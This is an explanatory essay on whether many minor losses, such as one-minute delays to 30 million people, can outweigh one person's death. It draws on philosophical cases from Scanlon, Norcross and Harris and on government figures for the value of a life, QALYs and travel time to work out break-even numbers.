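# One Death Against Many Small Delays: How Ethicists Compare a Life with Minor Losses Spread over Many People

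## The question and the cases that raise it

In ethics and welfare economics, aggregation means adding up gains or losses that fall on different people. When everyone stands to lose the same thing, most people add without noticing. Suppose a lifeguard has time to reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one, and anyone left behind will drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from the philosopher John Taurek. Going to the five seems plainly right, and the obvious reason is that five deaths are worse than one. The choice is harder when one person could lose a great deal and many others could each lose a little. At the extreme, one person could die, while each of the others faces only a headache or a short delay. The question is whether enough of these small losses could ever outweigh the death.

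Governments have to act on some answer to this question. A higher speed limit gets a great many drivers home slightly sooner but causes a few more deaths. Health services have to choose which illnesses to treat first, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) point out that, under the principles these services most commonly use, enough cases of toenail fungus can outweigh one young person's death.

In a hypothetical case, either one person who would otherwise have lived another 40 years dies, or 30 million people each lose one minute. The lost minute has no further effects, so nobody misses a flight and no ambulance arrives late.

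A year has about 526,000 minutes, so 30 million minutes come to about 57 years. In total, the crowd therefore loses about 17 years more than the person who dies. But each member of the crowd loses only one minute, which most will have forgotten by evening, whereas the person who dies loses all the life they had left. Both comparisons are accurate, and with 10 million people they would agree, because the crowd would lose only 19 years in total and the death would be the greater loss either way. Past about 21 million people, the crowd's total loss is greater while the individual losses are unchanged, so someone has to decide which comparison to go by.

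(The figure of 57 years takes for granted that a minute of waiting is as great a loss as a minute of life that death takes away. It may well not be, since people who are waiting are still alive. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, considered a version without this complication, which the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. There the choice is between giving one person an extra year of life and giving any number of other people an extra minute of life each. The good is the same on both sides, and only its division among people differs.)

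### Jones in the transmitter room

The best-known case of this kind comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils, 2019) quotes it in full. Jones is in the transmitter room of a television station when electrical equipment falls on his arm and traps it. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the station is broadcasting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits, but his hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Should his rescuers act now or wait until the match ends? Does it matter whether one million people are watching, or five million, or a hundred million?

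Scanlon thinks Jones should be freed at once, however many people are watching. A hundred million viewers would together miss about 2,850 years of football.

Jones will not die if no one helps him. He will suffer an hour of agony and then go to hospital with the same injury he would have had anyway, so his case bears only indirectly on the 30 million. Someone who agrees with Scanlon about the hour of pain will presumably say the same about a death, which is worse, but someone who would leave Jones in pain for the sake of a hundred million viewers might still refuse to let him die for them.

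Not everyone does agree with Scanlon. The philosopher Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post from the middle of that summer's tournament, granted that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might act now, but thought that as an appeal to commonly held convictions "this one fails". Most of the readers who replied made jokes. One of them, who signed as Ben, had a serious point: rescuing Jones spares him a harm, while the viewers merely go without a benefit, and people may react to that difference and not to any dislike of adding. (There is also a wrinkle in the plot. If an hour remains, it could be half-time, which usually lasts fifteen minutes, and then the rescue costs the audience nothing but the adverts. Van Gils, who heard this from Campbell Brown, says that Scanlon needs play to be under way.)

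In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) gives a case that comes closer to the 30 million. A large driverless train is heading for a man who lies unconscious on the track. A bystander can pull a lever that brakes the train, making all the passengers somewhat late, or let it kill him. Curran thinks the bystander must pull the lever no matter how many passengers there are. Curran asks readers to ignore the possible side effects of delaying an enormous train, such as a crash in the world economy or the deaths of patients who need urgent care. Otherwise there would be deaths on both sides, and the case would no longer compare one death with only small losses.

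In the third case, from Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997), a vast number of people have fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills one innocent person, which would end the headaches immediately. Norcross argues that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes alone, should accept that the killing is permissible for some finite number of headaches.

### Where the cases come apart

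Treating these as the same case, and using an argument about one against somebody's opinion of another, leads to at least three kinds of mistake.

Which outcome is worse is a different question from what one ought to do. Someone can believe that it is worse overall for 30 million people to lose a minute than for one person to die, and also believe that a rescuer who can prevent only one of these must save the life. Curran describes this combination as one diagnosis of the train case, on which it would be better, given enough passengers, if the train ran the man over, but still wrong to let it. On the rival diagnosis, no number of late passengers is worse than his death. People who hold either view will pull the lever, but the two views face different objections. A proof that enough delays are worse than a death would refute the rival diagnosis but not the combined view.

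Norcross's premises and conclusion are all about which outcomes are better. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, objects that many philosophers who are not consequentialists will draw no conclusions from such claims about what people may do, and that some deny that one outcome can be better than another. Dougherty therefore builds an argument entirely from claims about what is permissible.

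We can ask how bad an outcome is without having to choose whom to help. In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, an undated draft, a stagehand collapses just before the curtain rises at the opera, and helping means a short delay for the audience. In a second version, nobody needs help. The delay happens because the stage manager was chatting and forgot to call the conductor, and the audience consists of a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe). The draft describes feeling "curiously unmoved" by this delay, but someone who thinks that small losses always add up has to call it a catastrophe.

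Norcross's headache case involves killing someone to benefit others, rather than saving some people instead of others. A person who refuses to kill an innocent to relieve a billion headaches may object only to the killing. The same person might refuse to kill one innocent to save five others from death, where the individual losses are equally large, so their refusal in the headache case is no evidence of what they think about adding up headaches.

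Other writers use cases that involve no killing. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar discusses a choice between averting a minor, temporary headache for each member of a multitude and saving one person's life. In Dougherty's version, there is enough fuel to go to the north island and save Jones's life or to the south island and cure the headaches of a billion people, but not to do both. The example of the 30 million works best as a rescue of this sort, in which somebody can prevent either the death or the lost minutes, but not both, and did nothing to bring about either. Whether killing is morally different from letting die is then a separate dispute.

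The last difference is between the certain death of a particular person and a tiny risk of death for each of many people. Most people run tiny risks, and impose them on their friends, without misgivings. Dougherty's examples are driving Amanda to the airport to spare her the subway, though the drive slightly raises her chance of dying, and serving Ben raw fish because he will enjoy it more. If each of 30 million people runs a one-in-30-million risk of death in exchange for some small convenience, an average of one person will die. But if the risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and about a 26 percent chance that two or more people do.

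Whether that is the same choice as letting one particular person die for the convenience of the rest depends on when we judge it. Judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, everyone gets a small benefit at a tiny risk of death. Judged *ex post*, by what finally happens to each person, someone will probably have died. Beforehand, we could describe that person only as something like "the person who dies". Speed limits spread the risk in this way, but Jones and the man on the track are identifiable from the start, so we can't assume that a verdict about them also applies to speed limits.

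### Claims, and three families of answer

Philosophers often describe these cases in terms of claims, where a claim is a person's moral call to be helped. (Curran uses "complaint" for much the same thing.) On Luptakova and Voorhoeve's account, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. The person who could live another 40 years has a strong claim on both counts, because they would gain about 21 million minutes and would otherwise die. Each member of the crowd has a claim to only one minute and would be fine without it.

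The 40 years are a sum within one life, and van Gils notes that Scanlon does not object to adding of this kind. The dispute is about adding across people, and about what to do when their claims differ in strength.

The answers fall into three families. On full aggregation, enough small losses can always outweigh one great loss. On pairwise comparison, one compares each person's stake with each other person's, one at a time, and never sums them. On limited aggregation, one may sum lesser losses against a greater one only if each of them is serious enough. (Curran and others call this last view partial aggregation.)

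Someone who accepts full aggregation thinks that enough small delays can outweigh a death, but need not think that 30 million is enough. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total well-being, however it is divided, would count a year of life the same whoever gets it. If a lost minute is worth a minute of life, the utilitarian would spare the crowd the delays once it has more than about 21 million people. Someone else might give the dying person's years triple weight because that person is so much worse off than the others. The threshold would then be about 63 million people, so someone with this view would save the life at 30 million.

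On pairwise comparison, no number of one-minute delays outweighs the death. The rescuer compares the 40 years one person would lose with each other person's minute separately, and 40 years is always the greater loss, whether the crowd is 30 million or 30 trillion. Limited aggregation gives the same result, provided that a minute is too slight to count against a death, which everyone who holds the view would grant. Telling the two families apart therefore requires a case in which the many face heavier losses. Curran's example is a choice between saving ten people from quadriplegia and saving one person from death. On pairwise comparison, the one person has the strongest claim and should be saved. On limited aggregation, quadriplegia is serious enough to count, and the claims of the ten can together outweigh the claim of the one.

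In the same book as the story of Jones, as van Gils recounts, Scanlon suggested that blindness or total paralysis might be "relevant" to a death in a way that missing half an hour of exciting television is not, but admitted to being unsure how to argue for this. A few years later, in a reply to critics quoted in Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024), Scanlon wrote that the part of the book on aggregation had seemed the "least satisfactory".

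## How much a death takes away: remaining years and their quality

In the example of the 30 million, the person who dies loses 40 years of life. Measuring the harm in lost years reflects what philosophers call the deprivation account. On this account, a death is bad for someone to the extent that it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. A death can therefore be bad for someone even if it is painless and they no longer exist to miss anything.

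The size of that gap depends on how many years the person had left and how good those years would have been. Health economists combine the two in the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. In *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025), the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee gives the example of two people who each live one year longer at half of full quality, for a total gain of 1 QALY. If the person in our example would have lived 40 more years at an average quality of 0.8, they lose 40 × 0.8 = 32 QALYs by dying.

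Statisticians who study global health more often use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY. DALYs measure loss, so a health programme tries to avert DALYs and gain QALYs. A population's DALYs are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with illness or disability, weighted by severity. The usual method counts each year lost to death in full, even if the person would have spent it in poor health, so the same death comes to 40 DALYs.

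The 32 QALYs should be compared with the crowd's loss in QALYs, not with its 57 years, because the people in the crowd are not all in perfect health either. If their health also averages 0.8, their lost minutes come to about 46 QALYs (still treating a minute of waiting as a minute of life gone). The crowd's loss then exceeds the loss from the death above about 21 million people, as before, because adjusting for quality changes the comparison only if quality differs between the two sides.

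### How the loss changes with age and illness

According to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), a paper from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a 40-year-old American has an average of 40.7 years left, based on the 2023 life table. Adjusted for the health people typically have as they age, this is 33.6 QALYs, which implies an average quality of about 0.83.

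One can estimate the average loss at other ages from the same figure. Few people die between 20 and 40, so a 20-year-old has about 60 years left, or 31.6 million minutes. A 60-year-old has at least 20.7 years left, or 10.9 million minutes, because the average for 40-year-olds includes those who die before 60.

By this measure, a death at 20 is a slightly greater loss than 30 million lost minutes, while a death at 40 or 60 is a smaller one. Someone who only adds up years would therefore delay the crowd to save the 20-year-old but not the 40-year-old.

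Illness can lower the figure much further. If the person has cancer and would live only one more year even if saved, about 526,000 people losing a minute each would lose as much time in total. If that year would also be half as good as a typical year for the people waiting, the number falls to about 263,000.

Government economists usually also apply discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Kearsley reports that discounting reduces the 40.7 years to 23.1 at 3 percent a year and to 13.7 at 7 percent. The lost minutes all fall today and keep their full weight, so at 3 percent it would take only about 12 million people to match the death of a 40-year-old. Discounting makes obvious sense for money, which earns interest in the meantime, but it is much less obvious that a year of life matters less because it is lived later.

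The quality weights are also open to revision. They often come from surveys, and the Regulatory Policy Committee lists who defines quality of life as a standing objection to QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, consulted on a new set of weights in 2026. Changing only the weights made cancer medicines better value in a sample of 39 past decisions, described in NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*. For other conditions, it made medicines that improved patients' health without lengthening their lives worse value.

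### Lives or life-years

The British philosopher John Harris thought it wrong to rank deaths in this way. Holm (2024) recounts in *The Contested Value of Life* that Harris held that everyone who wants to go on living values one thing equally, the rest of their life. None of us knows how long that will be. A person of 70 and a person of 17 therefore suffer the same injustice if someone cuts their life short against their wishes. In a 1987 paper, Harris turned this into a rule for hospitals: "Each life counts for one and that is why more count for more." A health service should save as many lives as it can, regardless of how many years each patient will gain.

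Harris objected to QALYs partly on the grounds that they discriminate. He thought that a doctor who saves one patient ahead of another because the first will live longer or in better health treats the first as the more valuable person. He also complained of "double jeopardy". Someone who already has the misfortune of a disability gains fewer QALYs from being saved, because each year of their life counts for less, and so they also get lower priority for life-saving treatment.

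The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers both objections by pointing out that "saving lives" only postpones deaths, and that some postponements are much longer than others. Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, imagines a hospital with enough of a rare drug to save either Alice, who would live another 20 years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live another five years each. Under Harris's rule, the hospital would treat Brian and Cody. Chappell would treat Alice, because she would lose more than the two men combined.

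Chappell answers the charge of discrimination by distinguishing how much a person matters from how much a treatment would benefit them. Because Alice, Brian and Cody matter equally, Chappell argues, their interests should get equal weight, year for year. Treating one extra year for one patient as equal to twenty for another would give the first patient's interests far too much weight. Chappell finds the same principle in an example from Ronald Dworkin that Harris quotes with approval. Two children have the same disease, which is killing one and only making the other uncomfortable, and there is one dose of medicine left. A parent who flips a coin to decide who gets it is not showing equal concern.

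On double jeopardy, Chappell points out that analysts compare how well a patient would do with and without the treatment, and don't count the patient's health beforehand. If a treatment restored everyone to perfect health, disabled patients would get priority because they would gain the most. Chappell concedes that people who would still be in poor health afterwards get lower priority for life-extending treatment, but he sees this as unfairness in the world rather than in the policy.

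Chappell's reply is more convincing about the length of remaining life than about its quality. Harris admits that life-saving is always "death-postponing", and if so, it is hard to see why the length of the postponement should make no difference. In Parfit's version of our question, each of 30 million people could be given an extra minute of life. If every postponement of death counted as one life saved, this would count as saving 30 million lives. Harris would surely not accept this, but to avoid it he needs a rule about how long a postponement must be to count as saving a life.

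Holm finds another problem with counting rescues. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people worked ventilators by hand, in shifts, to keep paralysed children breathing. Each person who took over a shift arguably saved the child's life again, so one child might be saved several times a day. Counting the years gained instead avoids this problem.

Quality is harder to measure than remaining years because someone has to decide how much worse a year with a disability is, and people without the disability may get it wrong. Chappell grants that adjusting for quality is more controversial, and defends the general approach but not the weights that health services currently use.

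Some philosophers want to count both people and years. Chappell quotes Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein, who hold that saving five people for two years each preserves both ten years and five people, and that each of these has some value. Chappell replies that a person's years are not all equally important to them, which may explain why it sometimes seems better to spread years over more people.

Harris holds that all lives are equally valuable but doesn't say how valuable they are. Holm argues that the value can't be infinite, since two lives would then be worth no more than one. But if it is finite, some number of other benefits must add up to it, and Harris offers no way of finding that number, even for hip replacements. Holm would be willing to rule out trivial benefits, such as the relief of minor headaches, however many there were. Someone who counts lives as Harris does can say that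 five deaths are worse than one, but not how one death compares with 30 million delays.

### Newborns and young adults

The deprivation account implies that a newborn's death is usually the worst, because a newborn usually has more years ahead than anyone else. Many people reject this implication. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that a young adult's death is typically worse for the one who dies than a newborn's, even if the newborn loses twice as many good years.

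McMahan's alternative, the time-relative interest account, discounts the good life that death takes away according to how weak the individual's psychological connection is to the future self who would have enjoyed it. A 30-year-old has memories, plans and a character that will carry on for decades, while a newborn has hardly any of these. Suppose, for illustration, that a newborn with 80 years ahead has a connection to its future a fifth as strong as an adult's. Its death then counts as a loss of 80 × 0.2 = 16 years, while the death of a 30-year-old who would have lived to 70 counts as a loss of 40.

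If McMahan is right, a health service should apparently put young adults ahead of newborns. The philosopher Tim Campbell shows that this is harder than it looks. Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, describes two newborns, Alex and Ben, who will both die without treatment. A clinic can have only one of three medicines, which would have these results:

| Medicine | Alex dies at | Ben dies at |
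|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

Between X and Y, the clinic should choose Y, which gives Alex 30 years and takes nothing from Ben. Between Y and Z, a clinic that puts young adults first should choose Z, because Z saves Alex from dying at 30, while Y only saves Ben from dying as a newborn. But between X and Z it should choose X, since giving one newborn 80 years is better than giving another 70. These choices form a cycle, so a clinic that would pay a little for each improvement could pay to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, and end up where it began with less money.

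Campbell concludes that we should give up the priority for young adults, because the other judgements in the argument are more plausible. The case depends on how steep the reduction is. If a newborn's connection to its future were more than half as strong as an adult's, Y would beat Z and there would be no cycle with these ages, though choosing other ages would often bring it back.

Another way to avoid the cycle is to measure the connection at the time of the decision instead of the time of death. Alex and Ben are both newborns when the clinic chooses, so the same reduction applies to all their years. But Campbell notes that John Broome's objection then applies, because the decisions would not be consistent over time. Today the clinic would give little weight to Alex's life between 30 and 70. Thirty years later it would give those years full weight, and might regret its choice.

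McMahan thinks it is worse to die at 30 than at birth, but he rejects the objection that we should then let newborns die to spare them the worse death. Campbell explains why, using a case that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Suppose doctors save a man who lives another ten years and then dies of something else, which deprives him of a further twenty. If the doctors had failed, the first death would have deprived him of only ten years. The second death takes away more, but he was still better off for having been saved. So one shouldn't choose between treatments simply by asking which death would be worse.

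None of this changes the figure of 40 years. Someone with 40 years left is probably about 40, and Campbell says the two accounts usually agree from young adulthood onwards, unless something like dementia weakens a person's connection to their future. For a newborn's death, the accounts could disagree about the loss by tens of millions of minutes.

### Losses outside the sum

The 32 QALYs measure only what the person who dies loses. A death also leaves a grieving family, and perhaps children without a parent. Someone who adds up harms across people should include these in the total harm of the death, whereas someone who compares people one at a time would treat each mourner as having a separate claim, smaller than that of the person who dies.

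A separate question is whether grief and dependants should affect who gets rescued. Harris thought they should not, and he also ruled out social usefulness and moral worth. If rescuers counted grief, a hermit would have a weaker claim to be saved than a father of four with the same life expectancy, which many people would find repugnant. But grief does make some deaths more harmful than others, and rescuers who ignored it would be leaving out part of that harm.

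The sum also leaves out how long the person has already lived. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old each have ten good years left if someone saves them. Both would lose the same number of QALYs by dying, yet many people would save the 25-year-old. The reason, which bioethicists call "fair innings," is that someone who has not lived long enough to go through all of life's stages should have priority over someone who has. Holm reports that Harris at first accepted this as a reason for choosing between otherwise similar patients, but later rejected it and held that age should make no difference. Chappell suggests that those who believe in fair innings could give extra weight to years that go to people who have lived less. The larger that weight, the more of the crowd's minutes it would take to outweigh a young person's death.

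A total also does not show how the years are spread among people. The Regulatory Policy Committee asks whether ten extra years for one person should count the same as one extra year for each of ten people. The two are equal in QALYs if the years are equally healthy.

### What governments pay to prevent a death

Governments use these quantities to decide how much to spend on safety, and usually express them in money. The basic figure is the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $141 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent, on average, one death. This figure doesn't measure what any of them would accept in return for certain death, and most would probably not accept any amount.

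The British equivalent is the value of a prevented fatality. HM Treasury, which sets the rules for appraising UK public spending, states in *The Green Book* (2026) that this figure "is not the value of a life". The Treasury also warns that its values for deaths, life-years and QALYs are not for use in emergencies or rescues. Our example is a rescue, so a British official following this guidance would not use these figures to settle it.

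In the United States, HHS values each death that a rule prevents in 2026 at $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated with newer figures, uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The agreement between the departments is slightly weaker evidence for these figures than it seems, because both have mostly adjusted older estimates for inflation and rising incomes.

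HHS calculates the value of a life-year by dividing $14.1 million by the 23.1 discounted years that a 40-year-old has left. It uses age 40 because that was the average age in the studies behind the $14.1 million estimate. To value a QALY, it divides the same amount by 19.5 discounted QALYs. The UK Treasury's value per QALY is far lower, at £70,000 according to the Regulatory Policy Committee. NICE uses a still lower figure, roughly what the health service will pay for a QALY from a new medicine.

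| Who uses the figure | What the figure is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| HHS (Kearsley) | One expected death prevented | $14.1 million |
| US Department of Transportation | One expected death prevented | $14.2 million |
| HHS (Kearsley) | One life-year, discounting at 3 percent | $611,000 |
| HHS (Kearsley) | One QALY, discounting at 3 percent | $726,000 |
| UK Treasury (Regulatory Policy Committee) | One QALY, in 2020/21 prices | £70,000 |
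| NICE | One QALY, standard limit from April 2026 | £25,000 to £35,000 |

At the Treasury's rate, the 32 QALYs in our example would be worth £2.24 million before discounting. The UK transport department used a figure of £1.14 million, in 2000 prices, for deaths on the roads and railways, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. That figure would be a small fraction of the American one even if it were doubled to allow for inflation. According to its abstract, *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes deriving the values of a statistical life, a life-year and a QALY from the same evidence about people's preferences, so that the three would be consistent.

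Choosing between a value per death and a value per life-year raises the same question that Harris and Chappell dispute, but in terms of money. Preventing the death of someone with five years left is worth $14.1 million at a flat value per death, the same as for a 20-year-old, but about $2.8 million at HHS's value per life-year.

American agencies have mostly kept to the flat value, partly for political reasons. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65 in one analysis, and the outcry over this "senior discount" has deterred agencies from trying it again.

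In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that valued a child's life at $26 million, twice the value of an adult's. In its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), the CPSC pointed to signs that society puts children's safety first, such as safety caps on medicines and the money parents spend on baby-proofing. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. The reasons it gave in the Federal Register (2026) included pressure to match other agencies and the risk of losing in court. It also criticised the evidence, which came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and objected that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. These are good objections to that rule, but they don't settle whether a death at 10 takes away more than a death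 at 60, as it plainly does on the deprivation account.

NICE's limit also changed in 2026, from a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to the higher range in the table. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result.

The largest change of practice came in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean air rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency had previously valued a statistical life at about $11.7 million, according to Fortune (2026). Adler (2025) notes in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* that the largest benefits of major US federal regulations tend to come from rules that reduce the risk of dying.

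The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), summarises the EPA's explanation that the old money values suggested more certainty than the evidence supported, and that the agency would keep measuring cuts in pollution while it looked for other methods. An opinion article in Fortune objected that the new value of a life was zero. The EPA did not say this, but an analysis that puts a money value on an industry's costs and none on the deaths avoided can easily have the same effect. The UK Treasury says it values the risk of death because leaving it out "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

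## What a lost minute costs

The figure of 57 years for the crowd's loss comes from counting each minute of delay as a minute of life lost. But a woman whose train stops for a minute outside the station is alive for that minute. She can read, talk to the person beside her or look out of the window, and the delay doesn't shorten her life. She loses only the difference between that minute and the better one she would otherwise have had.

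Suppose a woman is taking a train to dinner with friends. She would rate an hour at the restaurant at 10, on a scale where 0 is no better than being unconscious. Her train is an hour late, and she spends the hour in her seat with a good novel, which she rates at 6. She loses 4 points because of the delay. If she had been dead for that hour, she would have lost all 10, so the delay is 0.4 times as bad as losing the hour. We can call this share *f*.

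If she doesn't mind the delay at all, *f* is 0, and if she would as soon have been unconscious, *f* is 1. It can also be higher. If she spends the hour standing in a packed carriage with a migraine and rates it at −3, she has lost 13, and *f* is 1.3. (A death takes away ordinary hours along with good ones, so *f* should really compare the delay with an average hour of life. If her average hour rates 8, the hour with the novel has an *f* of 0.5.)

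### What people pay to save an hour

Time can't be bought directly, so economists look at what people give up to save it. Some drivers pay to use the M6 Toll, an English motorway with a slower free alternative. If the toll is £8 and saves half an hour, drivers who pay it value an hour at £16 or more, and those who take the free road value it at less. By observing many drivers at different prices, economists can estimate what a typical driver would pay to save an hour, which they call the value of travel time. This is roughly the measure we need, because a driver deciding whether to pay compares an hour in the car with a better use of that hour.

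The UK's Department for Transport relies mainly on surveys because good data on real choices are scarce, according to its *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025). Respondents choose between imaginary journeys, such as one that takes 40 minutes and costs £3 and another that takes 30 minutes and costs £5. Anyone who picks the faster journey is willing to pay at least £12 per hour saved. The obvious weakness is that respondents don't have to pay for the journeys they choose.

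The current British values come from a large survey of this kind, which the Department reported in *Provision of market research for value of travel time savings and reliability* (2015). Commuters would pay an average of £11.21 to save an hour, in 2014 prices. The previous official value was £7.62. People travelling for leisure or errands would pay less than half as much as commuters. *Understanding and Valuing Impacts of Transport Investment* gives the figures in 2010 prices as £10.01 for commuting and £4.57 for other private journeys. The second figure is about £5.12 in 2014 prices. The Department announced in *Forthcoming change* (2025) that it would keep using the 2014 values, adjusted for the price year an analyst chooses. *Forthcoming change: appraisal updates* explains that the Department raises them by 1.5 percent a year on top of inflation for future years.

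The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) values an hour of travel time as a percentage of hourly earnings. The percentage depends on the type of trip, and *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) gives lower and upper bounds for testing. For 2026, USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) sets the value per person at $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities, in 2024 dollars. California's transport department values an hour of personal travel at $16.45 in 2021 dollars, according to its comparison of state and federal figures (Caltrans, 2026).

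Two features of these figures matter for the 30 million. Both governments count an hour of waiting for public transport as two hours, because people will pay more to avoid standing on a platform than to shorten the ride. The British multiplier comes from a review of more than 130 European estimates. Both governments also use averages, although rich people would pay more to save an hour than poor people would. The UK department does this for private journeys because investment would otherwise go to high-income areas. An ethicist would probably use averages too, since few people think a rich person's minute should count for more when the alternative is somebody's death.

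People can also do more with some delays than with others. *Safety and travel time in cost-benefit-analysis* (Holz-Rau and Scheiner, 2011) cites a six-week travel diary in which a small share of travellers seemed to put no value on saving time, and interviews in which some people described their journeys as a gift. For these travellers, *f* is close to zero. Economists now study such journeys under the heading of worthwhile travel time, as in *Worthwhile Use of Travel Time and Applications in the United Kingdom* (2020).

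### How many people it takes

With *f* in hand, it takes only a few steps to work out how many delays add up to a death. The death takes away 40 years of 525,960 minutes each (counting leap years), or about 21.0 million minutes. At 0.8 of full quality, that is equivalent to 16.8 million minutes in full health. Each member of the crowd loses one minute, which is *f* times as bad as losing a minute of life. Dividing the large loss by the small one gives the number of people at which the two sides are equal:

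people = (years left × quality × 525,960) / (minutes lost each × *f*)

| *f* | People needed, quality 1 | People needed, quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.70 | 30 million | 24 million |
| 0.56 | 38 million | 30 million |
| 1/3 | 63 million | 50 million |
| 0.1 | 210 million | 168 million |
| 0.01 | 2.1 billion | 1.7 billion |

For 30 million people, the break-even *f* is about 0.70, or 0.56 if the lost years would have been at 0.8 quality. Someone who accepts full aggregation should spare the crowd if *f* is higher than that and save the life if it is lower. If a delayed minute is a third as bad as a lost one, the crowd is less than half the size needed to outweigh the death, assuming the lost years would have been at full quality.

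(If the crowd's own health also averages 0.8, the quality weight cancels out, as before, and the break-even goes back to 0.70.)

Under the formula, ten-minute delays would need to affect only a tenth as many people to be as bad as the death. As long as *f* is above zero, some number of people is always enough, but that number may be larger than the world's population. If *f* is below about a quarter of one percent, delaying everyone alive by a minute would still be less bad than the death.

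### Reading *f* off the official prices

Governments put a price on both a death and an hour of delay, so one can try to estimate *f* from these prices. USDOT uses $13.7 million for an expected death, in 2024 dollars. If the death takes away forty years, or 350,640 hours, each hour of life is worth about $39. An hour of local travel, priced at $21.80, is then 0.56 times as bad as an hour of life lost, and 37.7 million people would each have to lose a minute to match the death. If 30 million people each lose a minute, the loss is worth $10.9 million, so an official who went by these prices would save the life.

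Dividing $13.7 million by the price of a minute, about 36 cents, gives the same number without using the victim's age or health, because USDOT puts the same price on every death. For a 60-year-old with about 20 years left, *f* falls to about 0.28, because the $13.7 million is spread over half as many hours, but the number of people needed is still 37.7 million.

An example that USDOT gives to applicants for road and rail grants shows that the official price of a minute doesn't depend on the length of the delay. At a level crossing, 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes, with an average of 1.52 people in each car. Over a year this adds up to 1.1 million minutes, or about two years of waiting, which USDOT values at $403,155. Seven people have also died at the crossing in ten years. At $13.7 million each, those deaths come to $9.59 million a year, or about 24 times as much as the waiting.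 The example adds the two amounts together, though nobody has to choose between preventing the waits and preventing the deaths, because a bridge would prevent both.

The conclusion about 30 million people changes easily with the assumptions, though. If the delay happens on a journey between cities, at $28.20 an hour, it takes 29.1 million people to match the death, so a delay to 30 million slightly outweighs it. If people are waiting on a platform, and their time counts double, 18.9 million are enough. Uncertainty about the dollar value of a death matters just as much. With the US health department's range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, the break-even for local travel would be anywhere from 18 million to 59 million people.

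The value of *f* is very different in other countries and decades. In the table, the British price for an hour of life is based on the Treasury's £70,000 per QALY, and all the figures for the number of people needed are calculated for a loss of 40 years in full health.

| Whose figures | An hour of delay | An hour of life | *f* | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDOT, local travel | $21.80 | $39.07 | 0.56 | 37.7 million |
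| UK, leisure and errands | £5.12 | £7.99 | 0.64 | 32.8 million |
| USDOT, travel between cities | $28.20 | $39.07 | 0.72 | 29.1 million |
| USDOT, waiting | $43.60 | $39.07 | 1.12 | 18.9 million |
| UK, commuting | £11.21 | £7.99 | 1.40 | 15.0 million |
| Hauer, US in 1994 | $6.71 | $4.59 | 1.46 | 14.4 million |
| Holz-Rau and Scheiner, Germany | €5.80 | €3.85 | 1.51 | 14.0 million |

The British rows compare travel prices from 2014 with a QALY price from 2020/21, and correcting for inflation would push *f* higher.

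The 1994 American row comes from *Can one estimate the value of life* (Hauer, 1994). An analysis of whether to replace stop signs with yield signs had priced a death at $1.5 million and an hour at $6.71. The average victim of a fatal crash loses 37.3 years of life. At those prices, 37.3 years of traffic delay, added up over many drivers, cost about $2.2 million, so the delays counted as worse than the death. Since then, the American price of an hour has roughly tripled and the price of a death has risen ninefold, which is why *f* is now so much lower, even though sitting in traffic has not become more pleasant.

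Holz-Rau and Scheiner found the same thing in the road plans of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Using the ages of the people killed on the state's roads in 2004, they calculated that the average victim lost 35.4 years, or about 311,000 hours. Planners valued a death at €1.2 million, or €3.85 for each of those hours, but valued an hour of private travel at an average of €5.80. To value the two equally, they would have had to raise the value of a death to €1.8 million.

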